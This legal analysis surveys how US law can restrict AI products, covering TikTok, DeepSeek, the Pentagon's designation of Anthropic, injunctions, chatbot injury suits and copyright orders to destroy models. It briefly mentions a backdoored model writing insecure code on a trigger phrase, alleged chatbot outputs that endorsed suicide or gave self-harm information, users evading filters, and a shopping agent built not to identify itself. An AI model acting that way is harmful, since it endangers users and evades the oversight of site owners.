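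### The TikTok law

The supply-chain rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts informational materials. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the same statute to order TikTok off the American market. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the order, largely because people use TikTok to exchange videos and other material that the exemption protects. Congress then wrote a separate law without the exemption, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024.

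The Act gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the app's American business or lose access to the market. A sale counted only if the president determined that no foreign adversary would control the app afterwards and that the new business would have no operating relationship with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the algorithm that selects videos.

If ByteDance did not sell, the penalties would fall on other companies. The Act prohibits app stores from distributing or updating a covered app for users in the United States, and hosting companies from providing the servers that make this possible. The Attorney General can seek up to $5,000 for each American user who got access through the violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was around $850 billion. Users face no penalty and do not have to delete the app. The ban can work without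 the foreign company's cooperation because Apple, Google and the large cloud companies are subject to American courts.

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld it without a recorded dissent. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, treated the Act as content-neutral, and applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It held that the Act met this test because it was meant to prevent China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. The Court did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. It said its holding was narrow and depended on TikTok's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary.

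TikTok shut down for American users on the night of January 18, a few hours before the deadline, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Service returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised not to enforce the law. On January 20 he ordered the Justice Department to hold off for 75 days, and he renewed the delay in April, June and September. The Act allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that binding agreements for a sale were in place, but no such agreements existed. Attorney General Pam Bondi assured the companies in writing that they would face no liability. Apple and Google restored the app in February.

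The sale closed on January 22, 2026, a year after the deadline. A joint venture took over the American app's data and algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. The venture licenses ByteDance's algorithm and retrains it on American data. Whether this satisfies the Act's ban on cooperation over the algorithm is debatable, but the Act leaves that decision to the president, and Trump approved the plan in September 2025.

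### A Chinese chatbot and its weights

DeepSeek offers Americans a chatbot through a website and a phone app, both running on its own servers in China. It also publishes the weights of its models, which American companies and hobbyists run on their own machines.

The supply-chain rules would probably cover DeepSeek's chatbot, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company under Chinese jurisdiction and its users' prompts go to China. The Commerce Department would also need to find that the app poses a risk and give the company a chance to respond before it could order app stores and hosts to stop carrying the app. It could also write a rule for a whole class of products, as it did in January 2025, when it barred certain Chinese and Russian software from connected cars starting with the 2027 model year.

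The weights would be harder to ban. The rules cover technology that a foreign company "designed" or "developed," so an American cloud company that offers a DeepSeek model on its own servers would probably be dealing in covered technology. The Kaspersky ban applied to American firms that built Kaspersky's code into their own products. But Kaspersky's program kept a live connection to its maker, while weights on an American server send nothing to China, and DeepSeek can't alter them after the download. Commerce would have to show that the file itself is dangerous, for example because the developer trained the model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. DeepSeek could also argue that weights it gives away to anyone are informational materials.

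A successful order could stop American websites from offering the weights and American cloud providers from running them. Copies already downloaded would stay in use, and no cut-off in updates would degrade them as it did installed copies of Kaspersky's software.

The TikTok law may not cover even a foreign-owned chatbot. Apart from ByteDance's apps, the Act applies to an app only if a foreign adversary controls the company, the company runs a service with more than a million monthly users on which people can see content that other users have created, and the president determines that the app poses a significant threat to national security. The president must publish a notice and send Congress a report at least 30 days before making that determination, and the company then has 270 days after the determination to sell. A chatbot that answers only the person typing doesn't meet the requirement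 for user-created content, although a feature for publishing conversations might bring it closer.

The Act excludes the weights almost entirely, because it covers websites and apps that the foreign company operates, directly or through an affiliate. If an American company puts a DeepSeek model behind its own website, DeepSeek is not operating the site. The Supreme Court's reasoning would also apply poorly, because it relied on the data a foreign government could collect, and a model running on a user's own laptop sends that government none.

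A 2025 bill from Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. The ban was broad enough to cover model weights directly, which could have made an ordinary download of them unlawful. Congress has not enacted the bill.

The Commerce Department could also put DeepSeek on its Entity List, which would hinder the company's purchases of American technology but leave its chatbot available. American exporters need a license to ship controlled goods to listed companies. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), but the administration held off in June to avoid friction with Beijing. As with TikTok, the decision depended on relations with China as well as on any finding about the product.

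### DeepSeek and the federal government

Federal action against DeepSeek has so far concentrated on the government's own computers. A December 2025 law addressed its use on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, and a broader order followed in July 2026 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The 2018 act created a council of agencies to study suppliers and recommend whether to exclude them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

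Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order on July 24, but the public learned of it only in October, when DHS published it in the Federal Register. Civilian agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek products at once. They also had to remove the ones they had or request an exception, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to make that request and needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission. If the 60 days ran from the date of the order, they ended four weeks before it was published.

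DHS was mainly concerned that data typed into DeepSeek's apps could reach the Chinese government. It added that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, although the technical research it cited found flaws in the company's iPhone app. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching" national security (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*).

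The order also covers outside products built on DeepSeek's technology, so an American company that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers may have to keep its product out of civilian agencies. The TikTok law would not cover such a product. A Senate bill to bar DeepSeek from executive agencies is narrower than the order. It covers the company's app and successor services from its owner, High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Agencies may struggle to apply the order's wider wording, since a vendor need not advertise which model its product runs on.

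The federal order does not apply to private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). State restrictions from early 2025 have similar limits. Virginia's *EO 46* (2025), for example, barred the DeepSeek app from state equipment and networks and gave employees and contractors until February 12, 2025 to delete it. DeepSeek's models remain widely available to Americans, mostly for free, but private companies may still avoid them. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect software firms and cloud providers to take the federal order into account. This is probably especially true of firms that hope to sell to the government.

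### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Purchasing law can also exclude an American supplier. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, including Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

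On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Anthropic did not agree. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, although Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

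Anthropic received the Pentagon's formal letters on March 4, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). The letters relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the actions under each in a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the Pentagon's national security systems and defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary." The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the 2018 Act behind the DeepSeek order and lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's purchases. Its definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," so the government does not need to portray an American company as an adversary.

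Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The order also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk.

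The facts behind the ruling were largely undisputed. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but later conceded that the company had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic's usage limits were only contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national defense, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

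In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that the ruling undervalues the Pentagon's need for certainty, because a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. That is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Judge Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to ban the company from dealing with any defense contractor.

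The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second statute and was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

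The courts disagree largely about how much a judge should defer to the Pentagon, but the broader wording of the second statute also helped the government. That breadth worries other suppliers. Every AI company decides how its models behave, so if this influence is itself a risk, the definition could fit any of them. The trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, also warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

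On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November, and the appeals ruling stood.

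### Why the public kept access

Both statutes govern what the government buys. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor. The formal designation did not prevent Anthropic from selling to anyone else, and in June, three months after the letters, the company released Fable 5 to the general public. The financial damage could still be serious, because customers who want military work may drop a designated supplier. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

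The ban Hegseth announced in February on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic might have taken Claude offline for ordinary customers without any order against the model. Anthropic relies on computing power from Amazon, which also does business with the military. If Amazon had obeyed the ban literally, it would have had to stop serving Anthropic. Judge Lin called this a "secondary boycott" and held that the statute did not authorize it.

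## Court injunctions against software and AI products

Federal officials issued the export letter and the Kaspersky ban, but a company or an individual can also try to force a product off the market by suing its maker and asking for an injunction. The plaintiff needs an ordinary legal claim, such as patent infringement or negligence.

### Orders before and after trial

A temporary restraining order keeps matters as they are until a judge can hear both sides. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without hearing the defendant if the plaintiff faces immediate harm. It expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the defendant agrees to a longer period. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendant and can last until the end of the trial. A judge can grant a permanent injunction after the plaintiff has won. Developers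 retire models quickly, so anyone who wants a particular one withdrawn will usually need an order before trial.

The test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, arguing that the noise injures whales. The Court lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't later make up for. The justices called that standard "too lenient," as Brown and Fazio recount, and held that such harm must be likely.

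Courts apply a similar test to permanent injunctions, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006). A jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patent on a method for online sales between private individuals. The trial judge awarded damages but refused to order eBay to stop infringing. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed that refusal under its "general rule" that courts should grant an injunction against infringers unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Supreme Court rejected this rule and held that patent owners must pass the same test as other plaintiffs.

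| | Preliminary injunction (*Winter*) | Permanent injunction (*eBay*) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | The plaintiff is likely to win | The plaintiff has won |
| Harm | Irreparable harm is likely without the order | The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury, and money is not an adequate remedy |
| Hardship | The balance favors the plaintiff | The balance justifies an order |
| Public | The order is in the public interest | The order would not harm the public interest |

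Before *eBay*, a patent owner who won at trial could expect an injunction almost automatically, so the owner of a patent on even a small component could threaten a whole product. Patent owners who sell a competing product still often get injunctions, but those who only license their patents usually have to accept money, because they wanted royalties anyway. The owner of a patent on one step in training or running AI models would therefore have a poor chance of shutting a model down, unless the owner also sold models.

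The Ninth Circuit applies the *Winter* test somewhat flexibly. It allows a preliminary injunction when the plaintiff has raised only "serious questions" about the legal claim, provided that the balance of hardship tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor and the requirements on harm and the public interest are met. This matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

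### Whom an order binds

Rule 65(d) requires a judge to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing, so an order to "make the model safe" would be too vague to enforce. An injunction binds the defendant, its employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. If a judge orders a developer to stop offering a model, a cloud company that knowingly helps the developer keep it running can also be held in contempt. People who downloaded an open-weight model earlier and run it for their own purposes are not acting together with the developer, so the plaintiff would have to sue them separately.

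*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits who an injunction can protect. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop recognizing the citizenship of some children born in the United States, and several judges had blocked the policy nationwide. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The case concerned orders against the government, but the Court relied on powers that Congress gave federal courts in 1789, which also support injunctions against companies. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion gives the example of a neighbor who plays loud music at night. The only way a judge can protect the person who sued is to order the neighbor to turn it down, which benefits the whole street. The Court also left class actions available, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf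 of a larger group.

A plaintiff who gets an injunction before trial normally has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. Judges have wide discretion over the amount and sometimes require no bond. The defendant can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, but it stays in force during the appeal unless the trial judge or the appeals court grants a stay. Judges deciding on a stay mainly consider whether the appeal is likely to succeed and who would be harmed in the meantime.

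### Napster

Napster, an online music-sharing service, closed because it could not meet the terms of an injunction. Its users copied songs directly from one another's computers, using an index on Napster's servers to find who had which song. Record companies sued in December 1999, and in July 2000 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop helping users copy the companies' recordings. The Ninth Circuit stayed the order two days later, just before it was due to take effect.

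In February 2001 the appeals court agreed that Napster was probably liable but found the injunction too broad. It required the record companies to identify their songs before Napster had to block them, as far as its system allowed. The court also left in place a $5 million bond, although Napster valued itself at $1.5 billion or more.

Patel's revised order of March 2001 gave Napster three business days to block each song on the companies' lists. To find the songs, Napster searched its index for song and artist names, but users got around this by misspelling the names. It then switched to software that recognized the recordings themselves. Napster took file sharing offline at the start of July to install the new filter, which it described as more than 99% effective. Patel ordered the company to keep the service off until it had made every effort to reduce infringement to zero. The Ninth Circuit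 stayed this order as well, but Napster never reopened its free service. In 2002 the appeals court upheld the shutdown, and Napster went bankrupt.

Napster closed because the judge expected its filter to work almost perfectly, which it could not do. The judge had not set out to close the company, and the first version of the order had not closed it. The closure was effective because Napster's users depended on its index, much as users of a hosted model depend on its developer's servers. Many users moved to Kazaa and similar programs, which had no central index to switch off.

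### The BlackBerry case

A patent suit nearly shut down the BlackBerry. NTP, a small Virginia company that held patents on wireless email and made no products, sued the device's Canadian maker, Research in Motion (RIM). In 2002 a jury found that RIM had infringed the patents. In 2003 Judge James Spencer ordered RIM to stop selling and supporting BlackBerrys in the United States, but he stayed the order while RIM appealed.

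RIM argued that American patents did not reach its system because a crucial part, the message relay, was in Ontario. The Federal Circuit partly disagreed in 2005, holding that American customers used the system in the United States because they controlled it and benefited from it there, but that method patents apply only if every step takes place in the country. By this reasoning, a developer could not escape every American patent by moving its model to servers abroad.

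When the Supreme Court declined to hear RIM's case in January 2006, more than three million American subscribers faced losing their email. The Justice Department told Spencer that government employees relied on BlackBerrys and that it would be hard to tell them apart from other users. The Patent Office was re-examining NTP's patents and had provisionally rejected them. RIM also said it had prepared software that avoided the patents. Even so, RIM paid NTP $612.5 million to settle on March 3, 2006. The Supreme Court decided *eBay* ten weeks later. Under the new test, Spencer might well have limited NTP to damages because it had no product to protect, and RIM would have had less reason to pay so much.

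### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the Assistant, an AI agent that can shop on a user's behalf. The Assistant is part of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer, and as the agent works, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return its next instructions, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026).

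Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's products could not use the Amazon store, and repeated the warning afterwards. Perplexity did not have Comet's agent identify itself to websites, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It asked for a preliminary injunction the same day.

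Judge Maxine Chesney called the question close but ruled for Amazon on March 9. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy data it had obtained there, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. She did not require a bond. The order is the most successful injunction so far against an AI agent, but it would have left Comet free to visit the rest of the web and did not restrict Perplexity's models.

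The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it before the week was over, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On August 4 the appeals court vacated it.

The appeals court decided mainly that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, which the anti-hacking law requires for liability. The user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers never did, and the court treated the agent as the user's tool. It worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary customers into accomplices to a crime. It also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon had argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, and its security expert could not reproduce all the risks he described.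 The court concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

The ruling is narrow. The judges said that a company might control its agent enough to count as the one gaining access, and they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, including tort law. In a comment published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

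The full Ninth Circuit refused on September 10 to reconsider Amazon's case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law. By then it had found a faster remedy against a different agent, since a website that can recognize an agent can block it without a court order. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse from its store on a Sunday evening after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that the agent was violating Amazon's terms.

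### Injury suits against chatbot makers

Some people who say that a chatbot injured them, or contributed to a relative's death, have asked judges to order changes to the product for all users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Besides damages, she asked for filters on harmful content, warnings to parents, and limits on the use of children's data in training. In December 2024 two Texas families asked a federal court to take Character.AI offline until the company fixed its alleged defects.

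The companies' defenses raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide by two people who became severely ill after relying on it, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be treated differently.

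Judge Anne Conway applied a similar distinction in May 2025. She allowed Garcia to pursue product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app, such as its lack of reliable age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in its conversations. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Her ruling came on a motion to dismiss and does not bind other courts, but it helps show which remedies are realistic. A plaintiff who blames the lack of age checks can ask the judge to require them, whereas an order restricting what the chatbot says would suppress words in advance, which American courts rarely allow if the words count as speech.

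The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants settled four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, with no court order against it.

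The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California state court in San Francisco in August 2025. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The Raines asked for age verification, parental controls, refusals that users cannot get around, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and regular independent audits. None of these would require OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam misused the product in violation of its terms.

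In February 2026 a judge combined twelve such suits, including the Raines', for joint handling and paused them until the court had assigned a trial judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o, the model at the center of many of the suits, from ChatGPT in February, so an order to remove it would come too late. A judge can still order other changes to ChatGPT.

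In a related federal suit, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself blames ChatGPT. In April, the judge refused to pause the suit for a state case brought by the mother's estate, according to coverage collected in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

The orders a plaintiff can get depend partly on whether the case is in federal or state court. Federal judges may not order future changes at the request of someone who faces no future harm. In a 1983 case, a man whom Los Angeles police had choked could seek damages but not a ban on chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. By the same logic, a parent whose only child has died may have no standing to ask a federal judge for a safer chatbot. California's courts are not subject to that rule or to *CASA*. Under the state's unfair competition law, one plaintiff who has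 lost money or property can ask for an order that protects the general public. The Raines included a claim under this law.

### One user against a model that millions use

Suppose a man becomes delusional after months of conversations with a hosted chatbot and spends several weeks in the hospital. He recovers, sues the developer in federal court over the chatbot's design, and asks for a preliminary injunction ordering the developer to switch off the model, which 50 million people use.

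A user who asks a court to order a chatbot withdrawn would first have to show that he faces future harm. He can stop using the chatbot, and the developer can close his account, so the judge might deny the request on that ground alone. Arguing that he can't resist opening new accounts would strengthen his case for standing, but it would mostly support an order requiring the developer to keep him out.

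The plaintiff must show that he will probably win. The judge would have to accept that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective, and that the design caused his illness. Causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove, since psychotic episodes often have several causes and many people use the same chatbot without becoming ill. Serious illness counts as irreparable harm, but he would have difficulty showing that it is likely to happen again.

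The balance of hardship would be heavily against him. If the model earns its developer $200 million a month and the trial is 18 months away, a shutdown until then would cost the developer $3.6 billion. He could not post a bond of that size. A judge can reduce or waive the bond, but would still have to weigh the loss against a danger that the plaintiff can largely avoid by himself. Other customers would lose a service they had built into their work, as Legion LegalTech did in June. His best argument would be that a shutdown serves the public interest, because other vulnerable users may be in danger without knowing it. But a judge could respond to that danger by ordering warnings or limits on long conversations, which would harm everyone else far less.

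Even if the plaintiff won on all these points, *CASA* would probably rule out a shutdown, because the developer could give him complete relief by closing his account and leaving the others open. Loud music is different because turning it off for one neighbor turns it off for the whole street.

Protecting one plaintiff sometimes requires changing a product for all users. If a chatbot tells anyone who asks that a particular woman is a convicted thief, closing her account won't help her, because the harm comes from other people's conversations. The developer could probably protect her by blocking answers about her for all users. Injured users could also bring a class action on behalf of, for example, everyone under 18. If a judge ordered protection for the whole class, a developer with no reliable way to identify minors might have to restrict everyone, much as Anthropic did when it could not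 identify foreigners. A state can also sue on the public's behalf, as Florida has done against OpenAI.

A plaintiff with a strong case might come closer to forcing a withdrawal by asking a judge to forbid a specific output, such as instructions for suicide, because judges are more willing to do that than to close a service. No developer can guarantee that a model will never produce a given output, since the same question can draw different answers and users keep finding new ways around filters. If 50 million people use a model and one request in a million gets past the filter, some will get past it every day. A judge who demanded reasonable efforts would leave the model running with better filters, but one who allowed no failures at all, as Judge Patel did with Napster, could force the developer to take the model offline.

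## Copyright suits and orders to destroy a model

Congress has authorized federal judges to order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright and of the things used to make them, whereas a parent who sues over a chatbot has to persuade a judge to design a remedy. Several copyright owners argue that this power covers AI models trained on their work. As of early December 2026, no U.S. court appears to have ordered a generative model (one that produces new text, images or sound) destroyed or withdrawn on copyright grounds. However, the music generator Suno retired all its older models after promising a record company that it would.

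### What sections 502 and 503 allow

Section 502 of the Copyright Act lets a federal judge issue temporary and final injunctions to stop infringement. An injunction applies throughout the country, so a songwriter who wins one in Nashville can enforce it against a developer in San Francisco.

Section 503 covers objects. While a case is pending, a judge can impound copies that the plaintiff claims are infringing, along with "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives, or other articles" that can reproduce them (Justia, *17 U.S.C. § 503*, 2024). After a final judgment, the judge can order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of the same things (FindLaw, *17 U.S.C. § 503*). To avoid needless waste, the judge might instead have the articles sold or delivered to the plaintiff, according to the congressional notes in PolicyRisk's *Title 17*. With a model, a judge might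 let the developer keep the weights for research but forbid it to sell access.

Neither remedy is automatic. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that section 503(b) allows courts to order destruction but doesn't require it, and that judges decide by applying the four-part *eBay* test for permanent injunctions. So a copyright owner who has proved infringement must still show an injury that money can't repair.

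A copyright injunction probably cannot stop the government's own use of a model. According to the notes on Justia, section 502 does not permit an injunction against infringement for which the federal government is liable. The copyright owner can sue the government only for money, and the same rule protects contractors who infringe with the government's authorization. A judge who ordered a public chatbot shut down might therefore have to let a version keep running for the Pentagon.

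### Whether a model is a copy

A plaintiff can argue that the weights are themselves a copy of the work, or that they are an "article" with which someone can reproduce it. Both arguments depend on memorization. If a passage appears in the training data many times, the model may learn to reproduce the rest word for word when given the beginning.

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. A disk containing a compressed film is a copy even though people need a machine to watch it. By the same reasoning, a file of weights that yields the text of a novel when a computer runs it contains a copy of the novel. Researchers at Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University found in 2025 that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book.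 They counted a passage of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) as memorized if the model would reproduce it at least half the time.

Developers answer that weights record patterns across the whole training set and do not store the works in it. They are probably right about most works. The same researchers found that Llama had memorized only 0.13% of a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a suit against Meta. Image generators have even less room to store their training data. Stability AI's former chief executive once said that his company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file, or one byte for every 50,000 bytes of images. Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini tested 350,000 of the most-repeated images in the training data of Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, and recovered about a hundred from the model.

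A model can therefore be a copy of a few famous works but not of the rest, and plaintiffs would have to show that theirs are among the few. The "article" argument doesn't avoid this problem. A photocopier can reproduce any book, but because it doesn't contain the books, no judge would order it destroyed.

American judges have dealt only in passing with whether a model is itself a copy or adaptation of the works it was trained on. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed a claim that Meta's Llama models were adaptations of the plaintiffs' books, calling the theory "nonsensical." In August 2024, Judge William Orrick of the same court let artists proceed with a claim that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their pictures, partly because of a remark by Stability AI's chief executive, but he decided only that the claim was plausible. According to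 Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), motions that could resolve the artists' case were expected during 2026. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, also of that court, assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of books and still ruled that the training was lawful.

In November 2025 an English judge held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, but a week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. Neither decision binds American courts.

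Whether a model's weights are an infringing copy matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who posts infringing weights is distributing a copy. Copyright law lets an owner send a takedown notice to a website hosting infringing material, and the site must act promptly to keep its protection against liability for what users post. If the weights are infringing, a publisher could have a model removed from Hugging Face in days without suing anyone. The person who posted it could object, and the site could restore the model after about two weeks unless the publisher had gone to court. In March 2023 Meta used such a notice to get GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a program that downloaded leaked weights of its first Llama model.

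### Fair use in late 2026

A judge can order destruction only of copies that break the law, so developers' main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without a license. To decide whether copying is fair, judges consider its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. They are more likely to excuse copying that is "transformative," meaning it serves a new purpose.

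Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for developers on training in the same week of June 2025, but they disagreed about harm to the market for books. Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, a distinction that Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) makes in its headline. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing it had offered little evidence that Llama hurt their sales. He thought unlicensed training would be unlawful in many cases because a model can flood the market with competing books, an effect known as market dilution. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarizes Chhabria's position as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering by the plaintiffs.

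Both rulings depend on the evidence in their cases, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasizes. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues.

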